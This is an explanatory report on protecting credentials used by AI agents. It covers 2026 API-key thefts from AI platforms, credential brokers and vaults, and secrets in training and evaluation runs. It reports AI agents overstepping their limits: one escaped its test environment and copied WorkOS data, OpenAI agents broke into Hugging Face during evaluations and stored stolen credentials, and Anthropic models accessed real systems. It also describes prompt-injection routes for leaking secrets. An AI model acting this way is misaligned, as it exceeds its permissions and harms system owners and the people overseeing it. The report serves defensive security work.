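Checking an approval is harder when one service holds it and another makes the change. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact action. If someone withdraws the approval after the service issues the reservation, the agent can still use the reservation until it expires, as with an access token checked offline.

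One experiment used reservations lasting from 10 milliseconds to 10 seconds. The shortest often expired before the agent's program could use them. Longer ones didn't help when 16 workers tried to change the same record, because the first change left the other 15 reservations out of date.

### Thefts from AI platforms in autumn 2026

OpenCode Console lets a team share access to AI models by storing the team's provider keys in one place. Poireault reports that on the night of 16 October 2026, intruders got into an older system that OpenCode was retiring, beginning a breach that may have exposed those keys. OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked outside providers.

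Some of those users soon found unexplained charges. Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés* lists individual reports of nearly $450, more than $700 and $1,700. According to UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*, Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they considered compromised, and OpenAI returned the credits the attackers had used. OpenCode said it was also reimbursing users.

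Shutting down a system doesn't revoke the keys stored in it. Before winding the system down, a company could move its customers off it and then have them revoke the old keys.

OpenCode said the breach was related to a "large scale distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and stolen keys would be a cheap way to collect answers. But the company didn't explain how it knew this, and a bill for model use doesn't show what happened to the answers. Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found it odd to use the term for a cyberattack that steals API keys. The break-in, the blocked keys and the charges are well supported, though the amounts are users' own figures. The claim that the purpose was distillation still rests on OpenCode's statement.

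Northflank, which hosts applications and databases, had a similar theft two weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) quotes the company's status page for 30 October. Wiz alerted Northflank at 11:43 UTC, an engineer looked at the alert a minute later, and the company applied network fixes at 12:02, 12:50 and 13:05. It told customers to assume that the intruders had decrypted all their environment variables, and said users had reported unauthorised use of their AI keys.

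Northflank's fixes took 82 minutes, but they couldn't disable keys that the intruders had already copied. Those keys kept working until each customer read the warning and disabled them through the provider.

Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for developers, disclosed a breach on 1 November. Allam (2026) writes in *Security Disclosure* that an attacker accessed the environment variables of some organisations, and that the company blocked the exploit and e-mailed the owners of the affected accounts. Allam mentions no misuse of the variables.

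A platform can shorten R by asking providers directly to revoke keys. When Railway, another hosting company, found intruders in the systems that held its customers' variables, it asked the providers to revoke all the keys at once, according to Cooper (2026), in *Security Disclosure*. Railway also told customers to replace their secrets immediately, but it had paused all deployments. Customers whose applications had to be redeployed to pick up a new key may have had to choose between an outage and leaving a stolen key active.

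The login company WorkOS took five days to detect an intrusion. Its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributes the intrusion to a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its test environment. The agent was running ARTEX, an open-source program for automated break-ins.

The agent found an internal sales tool exposed to the internet and got in with a weak credential meant for developers' own machines. It first entered on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October. After the copying had ended, an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system. The agent took customer contact details and conversation summaries, and the researcher reports deleting them.

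The agent could guess that credential without anyone stealing it, so replacing it with another predictable one would not have helped. A limit on requests per minute would have slowed the copying, and WorkOS lists the lack of one among the causes.

Detection took longer at Brev, a cloud service owned by Nvidia, where *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) dates the intrusion to 4–20 October. These cases are consistent with CloudSEK's warning that copied credentials can stay usable for "weeks or months" (quoted in Business Standard). But that is an estimate from a company that sells security services, not a count of how many leaked keys still worked after a given time. The breaches above are also a poor guide to the average breach, since all of them were noticed and made public.

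### Resale and spending caps

Thieves want keys to AI models because they can resell the access. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises research by Google and Mandiant on services they call LLM Mixers. A customer pays the mixer and sends it a prompt, the mixer forwards the prompt with a stolen key, and the key's owner gets the bill. One mixer, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Google believes Jet Night could profit at that price only by using stolen keys.

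An attacker who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. At that rate, a thief who stole a one-hour token with 40 minutes left could run up roughly $80,000 in charges before it expired. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims revoked their keys, so it needs a steady supply of new keys.

Thieves often test a stolen key with a few calls before using it heavily. Infobae reports that one of the two stolen keys Wiz traced was used for between 14 and 120 calls a day for several days. On the fourth day, use jumped to about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, roughly 90% of them successful. An alarm based on total spending would probably have missed the early calls, but an alarm for calls from an unfamiliar address might have caught them while the owner could still prevent most of the loss.

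Owners of stolen keys can't count on a refund. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that Amazon and Google had begun refunding Railway's customers, while OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, was enforcing its no-refund policy. Railway promised to cover whatever the providers didn't refund. Like OpenCode, Railway suspects that the buyers wanted the keys for distillation.

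A spending cap limits the bill even if nobody notices the theft:

loss ≤ min(budget left under the cap, spending rate × exposure)

If a key has $2,000 left for the month, a thief spending as fast as Jet Night's supplier would use it up in about a minute, and the owner's application would stop too. A company can limit the disruption by giving each project its own key and cap, as Seemant Sehgal of the security-testing firm BreachLock recommends in Global Security Mag (2026). An alert without a cap is weaker protection because it depends on someone seeing it. One OpenCode user saw spending alerts from three providers just before bedtime, but would have found out in the morning if they had gone to bed earlier.

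The provider also has to apply the cap to the whole project or account, so that it covers everything a stolen credential can create. Google describes one group that used stolen keys to try to create more keys and turn on extra services in victims' accounts, quickly running up over $100,000. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes another attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to get around request limits. A cap on a single key would not have stopped either attacker. A key used only to call models also shouldn't be able to create other keys or raise the cap.

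METR often tests models without paying for their use, and when its API keys were stolen, it had no way to limit spending on each key. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that nobody noticed for weeks.

### The order of response

Suppose the company with the coding assistant learns that a thief has one of its cloud keys, and that the key can create others. The order in which it responds matters:

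1. **Revoke the key with its issuer.** Deleting a platform's copy isn't enough. After its own breach in November 2026, the website host Acquia told customers to delete old credentials permanently instead of disabling them, in Acquia's *Customer and Partner actions* (2026). The company should then try the old key and make sure the service refuses it.
2. **Find what the key could create.** This may include other keys, user accounts, service accounts and approved applications. The search should start from the earliest possible date of the theft, which may be weeks before anyone detected it.
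3. **Remove whatever the thief created.** In one case that Google investigated, an intruder had disguised a backdoor account as an internal tool for reducing bills. Each account the company finds needs the same search, because the thief may have used it to create more.
4. **Issue a replacement.** If the thief can still read the machine or platform that leaked the old key, the new one will leak as well. The company should close that route first and give the new key fewer permissions if it can.
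5. **Review the logs.** The company needs to know which data the thief read or changed, and a record of unexpected use will support a claim for a refund.

Poireault reports that Safeguard, a software security firm, gave OpenCode's users different advice, telling them to create new keys before revoking the old ones. This avoids an outage and makes sense when a key may have leaked but shows no strange activity. But if a thief is running up charges of $100,000 an hour on a key, even a ten-minute delay costs more than most outages.

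The last step is possible only if the logs exist and the customer can read them. Northflank told its customers on 30 October to replace all their secrets, and the next day it opened its audit logs to all of them, including those on free accounts, according to menow.fr's *Des clés API d'IA utilisées sans autorisation*.

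## Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

Revoking a stolen credential can stop the thief from using it, but can't prevent the theft. An AI agent gives thieves more opportunities than most software does, because it runs commands that nobody has reviewed and reads text that strangers wrote. Developers can prevent many thefts by letting the agent use credentials that it can't read.

### Where an agent can find a secret

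Suppose Omar's coding agent, which fixes bugs in the `billing` repository, runs in a sandbox and needs a GitHub token. The model, or a command it runs, could find that token in at least six places.

Omar might paste the token into the prompt. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, a tutorial for the company's OpenShell sandbox, has users do this when the agent asks how to log in. The model can then repeat the token in a later answer or write it into code. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) point out that agent software may also copy the token into the conversation history, logs and memory stores. These keep text by design, so deleting the original message may leave several copies behind.

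A developer might write a token into a tool description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does and how to call it. The model then receives the token with every task, and an attacker can use prompt injection to make the model reveal its instructions, including the token.

Developers more commonly keep secrets in environment variables. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that many agent frameworks guide developers to store API keys there unencrypted. Any command the agent runs can print them. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that storing a key in an encrypted secrets manager doesn't help if the sandbox then receives it as an environment variable.

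The token may also be in a file, such as a settings file or an SSH key. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, reports an audit that found credentials in shell startup files, in `.env` files in the agents' workspaces, and in settings files that every user of the machine could read. E2B, which provides sandboxes for agents, offers a function called `dangerouslyAuthenticate()` that saves git credentials to the sandbox's disk so that the agent logs in only once.

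Agents leak secrets through logs in a way that other programs don't. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found. For example, a developer adds a line that prints a request to check that it works. In an ordinary program, the output appears in a terminal, but agent software passes it to the model, so the key in that request enters the conversation.

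Chen and colleagues judged 89.6% of the leaked credentials immediately exploitable. They could find 76.3% of the cases only by reading a skill's written instructions together with its code, so a scanner that reads only code would probably miss most cases.

Finally, a tool's output can contain a secret that nobody stored in the sandbox. A login request may return a session token, or an error message may repeat the request that caused it, including the key.

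GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how a misled agent can leak the secrets it finds, either by uploading them to the web or by encoding them in public issues, pull requests and comments. Omar's agent has to open pull requests to do its job, so blocking unfamiliar websites would not stop it from leaking secrets that way.

### From a pasted key to a breach

Kenney and colleagues divide the path from exposure to breach into five stages:

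1. **Introduction.** A secret enters a prompt, a source file or a tool's settings.
2. **Propagation.** Software copies it into logs, memory and generated code.
3. **Trigger.** A prompt injection, a malicious tool response or an ordinary model error leads to disclosure or misuse.
4. **Execution.** The outside service accepts the credential and carries out the request.
5. **Persistence.** Someone uses the credential again from another computer.

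A developer can prevent most of the first two stages by keeping the secret out of the model and the sandbox, because software can't copy a secret it never received. The fourth stage is still possible because an agent that holds no secret can delete a repository if something else supplies the credential. Kenney and colleagues therefore call this separation necessary but not sufficient.

### How a credential broker works

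A credential broker puts this separation into practice from outside the sandbox. Suppose Omar's agent has fixed its bug, pushed a branch and now needs to open a pull request:

1. The agent's program prepares the request with a placeholder where the token belongs. The sandbox's network settings send the request to the broker and block other routes.
2. The broker identifies the run. When the sandbox started, it received a short-lived run token, which the broker matches to Omar and his task.
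3. A fixed policy checks the request. The host must be `api.github.com`, the method `POST` and the path the one for pull requests in `billing`, and Omar himself must have the right to open one there. No language model takes part, so hidden text in the repository can't talk the policy into an exception.
4. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to GitHub.
5. GitHub replies. The broker removes any credentials it recognises, passes the rest to the sandbox, and logs the run, the decision and the result without the token.

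The request that leaves the sandbox might look like this:

```
POST https://api.github.com/repos/omars-company/billing/pulls
Authorization: Bearer PLACEHOLDER
Run-Token: RUN_TOKEN_731

{"title": "Fix rounding", "head": "fix-rounding", "base": "main"}
```

GitHub receives this:

```
POST https://api.github.com/repos/omars-company/billing/pulls
Authorization: Bearer REAL_INSTALLATION_TOKEN

{"title": "Fix rounding", "head": "fix-rounding", "base": "main"}
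```

OpenAI includes a similar test in its instructions for developers building agents on its platform. The agent runs a command that requests a GitHub profile using the variable `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The request succeeds, but printing the variable shows only a placeholder.

The sandbox still holds one readable credential, the run token. What a thief could do with it depends on how narrowly the broker limits it. 21st.dev's *Security & limits* describes run tokens that expire, work only at the company's own proxy, and cover only the stored credentials assigned to that sandbox. A thief could still send requests through the proxy until the token expired.

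Encryption complicates step 4 because it normally prevents anything between the sandbox and GitHub from reading or changing a request. 21st.dev therefore installs its own root certificate in every sandbox, which makes the sandbox accept the proxy as though it were the destination. The proxy decrypts the request, adds the credential and opens a new encrypted connection to the real service.

Anyone who stole the private key behind such a certificate could impersonate websites to any sandbox that trusted it. Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes containing this risk by giving each sandbox its own certificate authority, which lasts only until the sandbox exits.

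*Caging the Agents* uses a simpler arrangement, in which a separate container called a sidecar runs beside each agent. The agent sends its requests for Anthropic to an address on its own machine, where the sidecar adds the API key and forwards them. The sidecar doesn't have to impersonate Anthropic, but the developer has to change the address in the agent's settings.

Products differ most in what they check in step 3. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the host, method, path, volume of data and the user's rights. OpenAI's vault for its agent platform checks the host, and its list of allowed hosts can't include a path. A company that wants its agent to open pull requests but not delete branches has to get that restriction from the token's permissions, GitHub's settings or a stricter broker.

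### Storage that nobody can read back

Developers have to give the broker its secrets. OpenAI's vault and the one described in Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* use write-only storage, which means a developer can save, replace or delete a secret, but the service never returns its value. Variables that Vercel's customers mark as sensitive work in much the same way. A thief who steals the developer's vault-management key can list the stored credentials but can't read their values.

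That thief might instead try to change where a stored secret can be sent, so that the broker delivers it to a server the thief controls. OpenAI's vault prevents this because changing the allowed hosts requires creating a new credential, which the thief can't do without the secret. Anthropic's coding agent similarly requires users to delete a secret and enter it again to change its hosts.

Write-only storage restricts only what the service shows its customers. An intruder inside the broker's systems may still be able to decrypt the secrets, as at Vercel.

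Replacing a secret in OpenAI's vault affects only new sessions, and deleting one doesn't stop sessions that are already running. Anthropic rechecks its vault during a session, so a replacement or deletion takes effect without a restart.

### The Corvic experiments

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested their company's own broker, Corvic Security Vault. In each of two experiments, they gave a Python sandbox access to one outside service through the vault, then ran a fixed set of probes whose expected results they had written down beforehand.

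A sandbox with no internet connection would also leak nothing, so the test first had to show that the broker worked. The test program requested the logged-in GitHub user's profile without supplying a credential. GitHub returned the profile, which means the vault had added the credential.

They then searched the sandbox. None of its 20 environment variables had a suspicious name or a value matching a common token format, and none of the 12 well-known credential files they checked for existed. The request their program prepared for GitHub had no authorization header, so the vault must have added one after the request left the program.

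The researchers also tested whether the vault would send the secret to the wrong place. They called three echo services, websites that return whatever request they receive, and found no credential in the replies. A call to OpenAI's API failed for lack of authentication, even with the GitHub connector attached. They also tried the internal addresses where programs on Amazon's and Google's clouds can normally get credentials for their machine, but both attempts timed out after six seconds.

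All 16 probes gave the expected security result, but one service didn't work. The vault was set up to send the key for an economic data service in a header, and the service rejected the request because it expects the key in the web address. Nothing leaked, but the agent could not have done its job. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately as a functional failure.

They describe the result as a functional check on a small, hand-picked sample, not a statistical estimate of a pass rate. They consider a confidence interval meaningless with only one to five probes for each kind of protection.

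The main gap is that nobody attacked the vault, and running more of the same probes would not fill it. The researchers didn't test redirects, the capture of refreshed OAuth tokens or an approved service under an attacker's control. They also ran no prompt injections, which they name as the most valuable next experiment. The 16 results show that the design can work under ordinary conditions and avoids several obvious leaks.

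In place of an attack test, Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats by judgement. They rated each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| An agent sends a secret to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| An agent finds a secret in its sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| A connector is set up wrongly | 9 | 6 |
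| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or error messages leak a secret | 16 | 8 |
| Outside content contains a prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

These scores are the opinions of the vendor's own staff and are useful only for deciding what to fix first. The ranking is still plausible, because the vault removes secrets that an attacker could copy, but a token with write access keeps that access when the vault adds it to a request.

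### How three coding agents handle secrets

Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all run coding agents in the cloud, and they keep different things away from them:

| Service | What it keeps out | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code cloud sessions (Anthropic) | The real GitHub token, signing keys and network secrets | Environment variables, and any GitHub token the user sets there |
| Codex cloud (OpenAI) | Setup secrets, once setup is over | Environment variables, and files that the setup script wrote |
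| Agentic Workflows (GitHub) | Credentials that the API proxy and tool gateway hold | The tools that the gateway offers |

A cloud session of Claude Code normally runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. Git on that machine holds a limited credential, which Anthropic's GitHub proxy exchanges for the user's real token. If the user hasn't set a GitHub token, a command that prints `GITHUB_TOKEN` may show only `proxy-injected`. The proxy blocks API requests for repositories that the user hasn't attached to the session, and it also blocks branch deletions and tag pushes.

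The proxy doesn't currently limit which branches a push can update. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) said that the proxy checked pushes against a configured branch, and an earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still described such a limit. A misled agent could now push to the main branch unless the company protects that branch on GitHub, as Anthropic advises.

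For other services, users can store network secrets, which a proxy adds to requests after they leave the virtual machine. A secret works in every session that uses the same environment, whoever started the session. If a whole company shares an environment, one employee's misled agent can therefore use a key that another employee added.

The agent can still read ordinary environment variables, and the default network settings may not stop it from sending them out. The allowed addresses include `*.amazonaws.com`, where anyone can rent storage, so an agent could probably send a key to an attacker's storage bucket there. Even with network access turned off, the session can contact Anthropic's API, and Anthropic warns that data may get out that way.

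Companies can also run these sessions on their own machines. Network secrets aren't available there, and by default the company has to supply the git credentials itself.

**OpenAI.** According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, a Codex setup script can use secrets, for instance to download a private library, and Codex removes them before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that the agent then works offline by default. Removing the secrets prevents a prompt injection from making the agent use them, which a broker can't guarantee.

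The drawback is that the agent can't use those secrets to log in to anything while it works. A developer whose agent needs an outside service may turn on internet access and put the key in an environment variable, which lasts for the whole task. The agent can then read the key and send it out over the internet. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the theft of code or secrets among the risks of turning on access.

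A setup script can also leave a copy of a secret behind. In the forum thread *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a developer describes a script that writes a GitHub token into git's settings so that it can download private code. Removing the token from the environment doesn't erase this copy, so the agent could read it unless the script deletes it.

Codex also saves a container's state for up to 12 hours to speed up later tasks. For business customers, everyone with access to the environment shares that saved state, so the leftover token could also reach a colleague's agent.

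GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents inside GitHub's automated jobs. GitHub puts the agent in its own container behind a firewall. The agent calls the language model through an API proxy and calls MCP tools through a gateway in another container.

This design depends on three privileged containers, which hold the firewall, the API proxy and the gateway. GitHub says it has to trust them, and it excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. A misled agent can still call any tool the gateway lets it use.

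### Secrets that a broker can't add

Some credentials are never sent in a request. To call many Amazon cloud services, for example, a program uses its secret key to calculate a signature and sends the signature instead of the key. If the program has a placeholder rather than the real key, it calculates the wrong signature and the service refuses the request.

Kortix, which sells an agent platform, gives other examples, including SSH private keys and the keys that programs use to sign automatic notices. Its network broker also can't handle logins for databases and mail servers, which don't use ordinary encrypted web requests. Kortix leaves all of these in the sandbox's environment, where the agent can read them.

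A company can sometimes keep a key outside the sandbox, along with the calculation that uses it. Docker's *Credentials* describes this for SSH, where the private key stays on the developer's computer and programs in the sandbox send data there to be signed. OpenAI recommends keeping such a key in the company's own application and giving the agent a tool for the one operation it needs. A misled agent could still request a signature on something harmful, but it couldn't steal the key.

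If an agent's program logs in with a stored secret and receives a session token in reply, Anthropic's vault passes that token to the sandbox unchanged. To avoid this, Anthropic advises developers to exchange the secret for the token themselves and store only the token.

### What can still go wrong

A broker adds the credential to any request its policy allows, including a harmful one. Suppose a comment in `billing` contains hidden instructions to publish the code as a gist, a small file that GitHub users can share publicly. The agent follows them and sends the request to `api.github.com`, the same host it uses for pull requests. If the broker checks only the host, and the token is Omar's and permits gists, GitHub publishes the company's private code. GitHub would refuse the request if the token were limited to `billing`.

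A stricter proxy could also refuse some requests. In NVIDIA's tutorial, the agent's first push to GitHub fails even though the user has just pasted a token into the conversation, because the sandbox's default policy permits only reading from GitHub. But a thief who copied the token from the conversation could use it without going through the proxy.

A broker can also leak the secret itself. Some brokers replace the placeholder wherever it appears in a request, including the body. An attacker could have the agent post a public comment containing the placeholder to an allowed host, and the broker would insert the real token before sending it. Anthropic's vault replaces placeholders in both headers and body by default, but developers can restrict the replacement to headers.

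Redirects can also leak credentials. An approved service can answer a request with the address of a different server, and if the broker follows the redirect and sends the credential again, that server receives it. Kenney and colleagues recommend blocking redirects that would send a credential elsewhere. A broker can also return the redirect to the agent's program and check any request to the new address separately.

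Error messages are harder to control because a faulty service may include the whole request in its reply. The broker knows which secret it added, so it can search the reply for that exact string. This search fails if the service has encoded the secret differently or returned a new one. The broker's own error reports also need to be checked for secrets.

### Does a broker only move the risk?

One objection is that the secrets still exist, and that collecting them in a broker gives attackers a better target. The LiteLLM flaw, for example, let any user of a gateway capture its stored keys. Kenney and colleagues raise the same concern about hosted platforms. They cite a 2024 incident in which Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to the secrets of Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications, and advised affected users to replace those secrets.

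The usual reply is that a company can defend one hardened broker more easily than thousands of sandboxes. The broker runs a fixed program that the company can review, while a sandbox runs whatever commands a model writes, and an attacker may influence those commands. The broker also gives the company one place to replace keys and inspect logs.

Suppose a platform serves 1,000 customers, each with one key. If each key sits in its own sandbox with a 2% chance of leaking in a year, the platform should expect about 20 keys to leak annually. If a broker holds all the keys and has a 1% chance of a complete breach in a year, the average is 10. Using a broker leaks fewer keys on average whenever the broker is less likely to be breached than a single sandbox, but one breach can expose all 1,000 keys.

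The objection also leaves out that many platforms already keep their customers' secrets in a central store and copy them into sandboxes. On these platforms, a broker removes the copies without creating a new collection of secrets. It does make the store easier to reach, because the broker has to decrypt secrets to answer requests from sandboxes that an attacker may control.

A company can reduce what a single break-in exposes by running several brokers, but only if each one holds different credentials. *Caging the Agents* describes a system with one such broker, a sidecar, for each group of agent containers. Each sidecar holds every kind of credential the agents use, including cloud account keys. If those keys are the same in every sidecar, breaking into one exposes them all.

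A company can also keep its most powerful keys away from the broker. Omar's company, for example, could store its GitHub App's private key on a separate machine that sends the broker only one-hour tokens for the `billing` repository. An intruder in the broker could then access that repository but no others.

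## Credentials in training and evaluation environments

Omar's coding agent does one job at a time, and his company knows which repository each job needs. An AI developer may run thousands of such jobs at once when it trains or tests a model. A broker can keep secrets out of every run, but the developer still has to decide whether the runs share one credential or each get their own.

### Many runs, untrusted code and shared services

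During training, a model may attempt thousands of tasks in parallel, each in its own sandbox. With so many attempts, even rare misuse becomes likely. If each run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of misusing its credential, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

The runs aren't fully independent, because the same model writes the commands in all of them. If it misuses a credential in one run, it may well do the same in fifty others.

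The code a model runs in a training or evaluation sandbox is untrusted because nobody reviews the model's commands before they run. Training reinforces whatever methods earn a high score, which may include ones nobody intended. In some security tests, developers also switch off safeguards to measure what the model could do without them. OpenAI, for example, has run hacking evaluations without the filters that block high-risk requests in its products.

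Each run has its own sandbox, but the sandboxes usually share services. One of these is a package mirror, an internal server that keeps copies of public software packages so that sandboxes can install them without contacting the internet. OpenAI used mirrors to reduce its sandboxes' direct access to outside sites and make installation more reliable. But every run connects to the mirror, so a run that can write to it can affect the others.

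### One credential for 1,000 runs, or one for each

Suppose the company with the coding assistant starts 1,000 two-hour training runs at once, all of which install packages from the company's mirror. The company could give every run the same credential, which never expires and can also write to the mirror because a team once needed to upload its own packages. Or the software that starts the runs could give each one a token that expires after two hours and can only read the packages its task needs.

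At 10:00, run 417 misuses its credential. The consequences depend on which kind it has:

| | One shared credential | A read-only token for each run |
|---|---|---|
| What run 417 can read | Every package on the mirror | The packages for its own task |
| What it can change | Any package, including those the other 999 runs install | Nothing |
| How long a copy works | Until someone revokes it | Until 11:00 |
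| What the mirror's log shows | The same account name for all runs | The number 417 |
| What revocation interrupts | Up to 1,000 runs | One run |

Sharing one credential across runs slows an investigation because the log records every request under the same name. If 1,000 runs each make 300 requests, the log contains 300,000 such entries. An investigator could try to match them to runs by time and network address, but sandboxes may share or reuse addresses.

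Sharing one token across runs also makes revocation more disruptive. By 10:00 each run has done an hour's work, so stopping them all could waste 1,000 hours of computing. Staff who aren't sure that anything is wrong may hesitate to do that. If each run has its own token, revoking one wastes an hour at most, so staff can revoke it first and investigate afterwards.

Issuing 1,000 separate tokens doesn't help much if each one can read a company's whole private code library, because a thief needs only one to copy the library. The company also needs a quick way to revoke many tokens together, in case a model misuses them in fifty runs at once. It could record which experiment each token belongs to and revoke them by experiment.

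The software that issues the tokens, like the private key of a GitHub App, has to stay on a machine that the model's code can't reach.

### Credential changes after the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems during internal security evaluations. The harm spread further because research workloads shared a credential and user tokens were publicly exposed.

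OpenAI had begun to deal with the shared credential before the break-in. It found unauthorised activity on its package mirror on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials that day. By the end of 6 July it had also removed the shared credential from new research workloads.

These changes didn't prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI couldn't revoke the exposed user tokens because Hugging Face had issued them to its users. OpenAI later removed the package mirror from that research environment.

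Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the intruder had touched, then began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It advised users to replace their access tokens too.

The stolen credentials also helped connect the two companies' investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside account. When it contacted Hugging Face, it learned that the company had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same event.

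Investigators also have to protect the credentials in their evidence. Hugging Face used a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and identify which credentials the intruder had touched. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on its own machines, so none of the credentials in the log left the company.

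### Keys in outside evaluations

AI developers also have other organisations test their models in sandboxes that those organisations run. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Someone had mistakenly left internet access open in a third-party evaluation environment.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, sets out practices for outside evaluators. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. Three of the practices bear directly on credentials:

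- The evaluator keeps API keys outside the environment where the model's code runs.
- By default, that environment can connect only to the model's own API.
- The evaluator checks this configuration before every evaluation.

An evaluator needs an API key to call the model, but the commands the model writes don't need access to it. The testing program can keep the key outside the sandbox, send the model its task, and pass only the model's commands inside. If the key were in the sandbox, those commands could use it to start other conversations with the model, which the evaluator's monitoring might miss.

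Limiting the sandbox to one connection reduces the places it could send a stolen secret. However, data could still get out through the API, as Anthropic warns about Claude Code's cloud sessions. If code in the sandbox could choose the API key, it could use a stranger's key to send data to the stranger's account. A proxy that always substitutes the evaluator's key would prevent this.

An evaluator can test the configuration by trying to reach an outside website from the sandbox and searching its files and environment variables for keys, much as Kenney and colleagues did with Corvic's vault. It is important to repeat the check because a small change to a settings file between two runs can restore internet access. Anthropic also wants evaluators to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access.

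Some evaluations need internet access. For these, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its assigned task. The practices don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards.

Anthropic also describes changes to its own systems, most of which it made before the July incidents. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that an account keeps even when its owner isn't using it.

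Suppose 50 engineers can always open the storage that holds a model's weights, but each needs access for only two hours a week. If they had to request it each time, each account would have access for 104 hours a year instead of 8,760. A thief who took over one of the accounts usually couldn't use it to open the weights. The thief could request access, but would then have to get the request approved.

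Anthropic now also requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. Without this check, a service may trust any request from inside the company's network, including an intruder's. The requirement means an intruder needs the credentials of a service that has permission to make the request.

Anthropic reported all of this itself, and did not say how many accounts lost standing access or how many evaluators have accepted the practices. The independent review it was planning with METR would cover the incidents, not these changes.

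### Contractors and the reported access to Claude Mythos

Outside contractors' access is harder to restrict than a sandbox's, because contractors need working accounts to do their jobs. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had made available only to selected companies and non-profits.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* summarises a report that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors allegedly used their legitimate access to Anthropic's services to reach the model. The group that gained access reportedly guessed Mythos's online location from Anthropic's names for earlier models, using information from a breach at Mercor, a recruitment company for AI work. The worker then reportedly let colleagues use the model.

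It is well established that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and that Mercor suffered a breach, which has led to lawsuits. But the unauthorised access, the contractor's role in it and the guessed location all rest on Bloomberg's reporting, and Tom's Hardware adds no confirmation from Anthropic. The claim that other unreleased models may also have been exposed has even weaker support.

If the report is right, the worker's own account could open a model it was never meant to access, so the worker didn't need to steal a credential. Hiding the model's address did little to protect it. Anthropic could have prevented this by limiting each contractor account to an approved list of models.

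Monitoring for unusual activity might not have revealed the group, because its members reportedly asked Mythos only for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. An alarm for hacking requests would have missed this, but an alarm for any use of Mythos by an account outside the approved list would have caught the first request.

A contractor's account can also stay active after the work ends. A developer can prevent this by setting the account to expire with the contract. Giving each worker a separate account lets the developer see who used a model and remove one person without interrupting the rest. In August, Anthropic said it was preparing practices for partners with access to Claude Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards.

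### How working keys enter training data

Training data can contain credentials. A web developer might paste an API key into the code of a page so that a contact form works. The browser downloads that code to show the form, so any visitor can read the key. Programs that collect web pages for training copy the key with the rest of the page.

Keys in public code repositories reach training data in the same way. Deleting a key from a file may not help, because the repository's history still contains the old version. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 GitHub repositories. Published datasets can contain credentials too. OpenAI reports that 14 of the Hugging Face user tokens exposed in the July incident were in a public dataset.

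Conversations with AI assistants are a third source of credentials, if a company trains on them. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) looked for secrets in a collection of conversations about code. A search for text resembling an API key found 1,380 conversations. A small machine-learning model then removed those that seemed to contain only placeholders, which left 209. The researchers read these and found real secrets in 111, including 84 where the user had supplied the secret.

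A company might also train on records of its own agents' runs, which can contain the credentials those agents used. This is another reason to give each run a short-lived token, which will have expired before anyone trains a model on the record.

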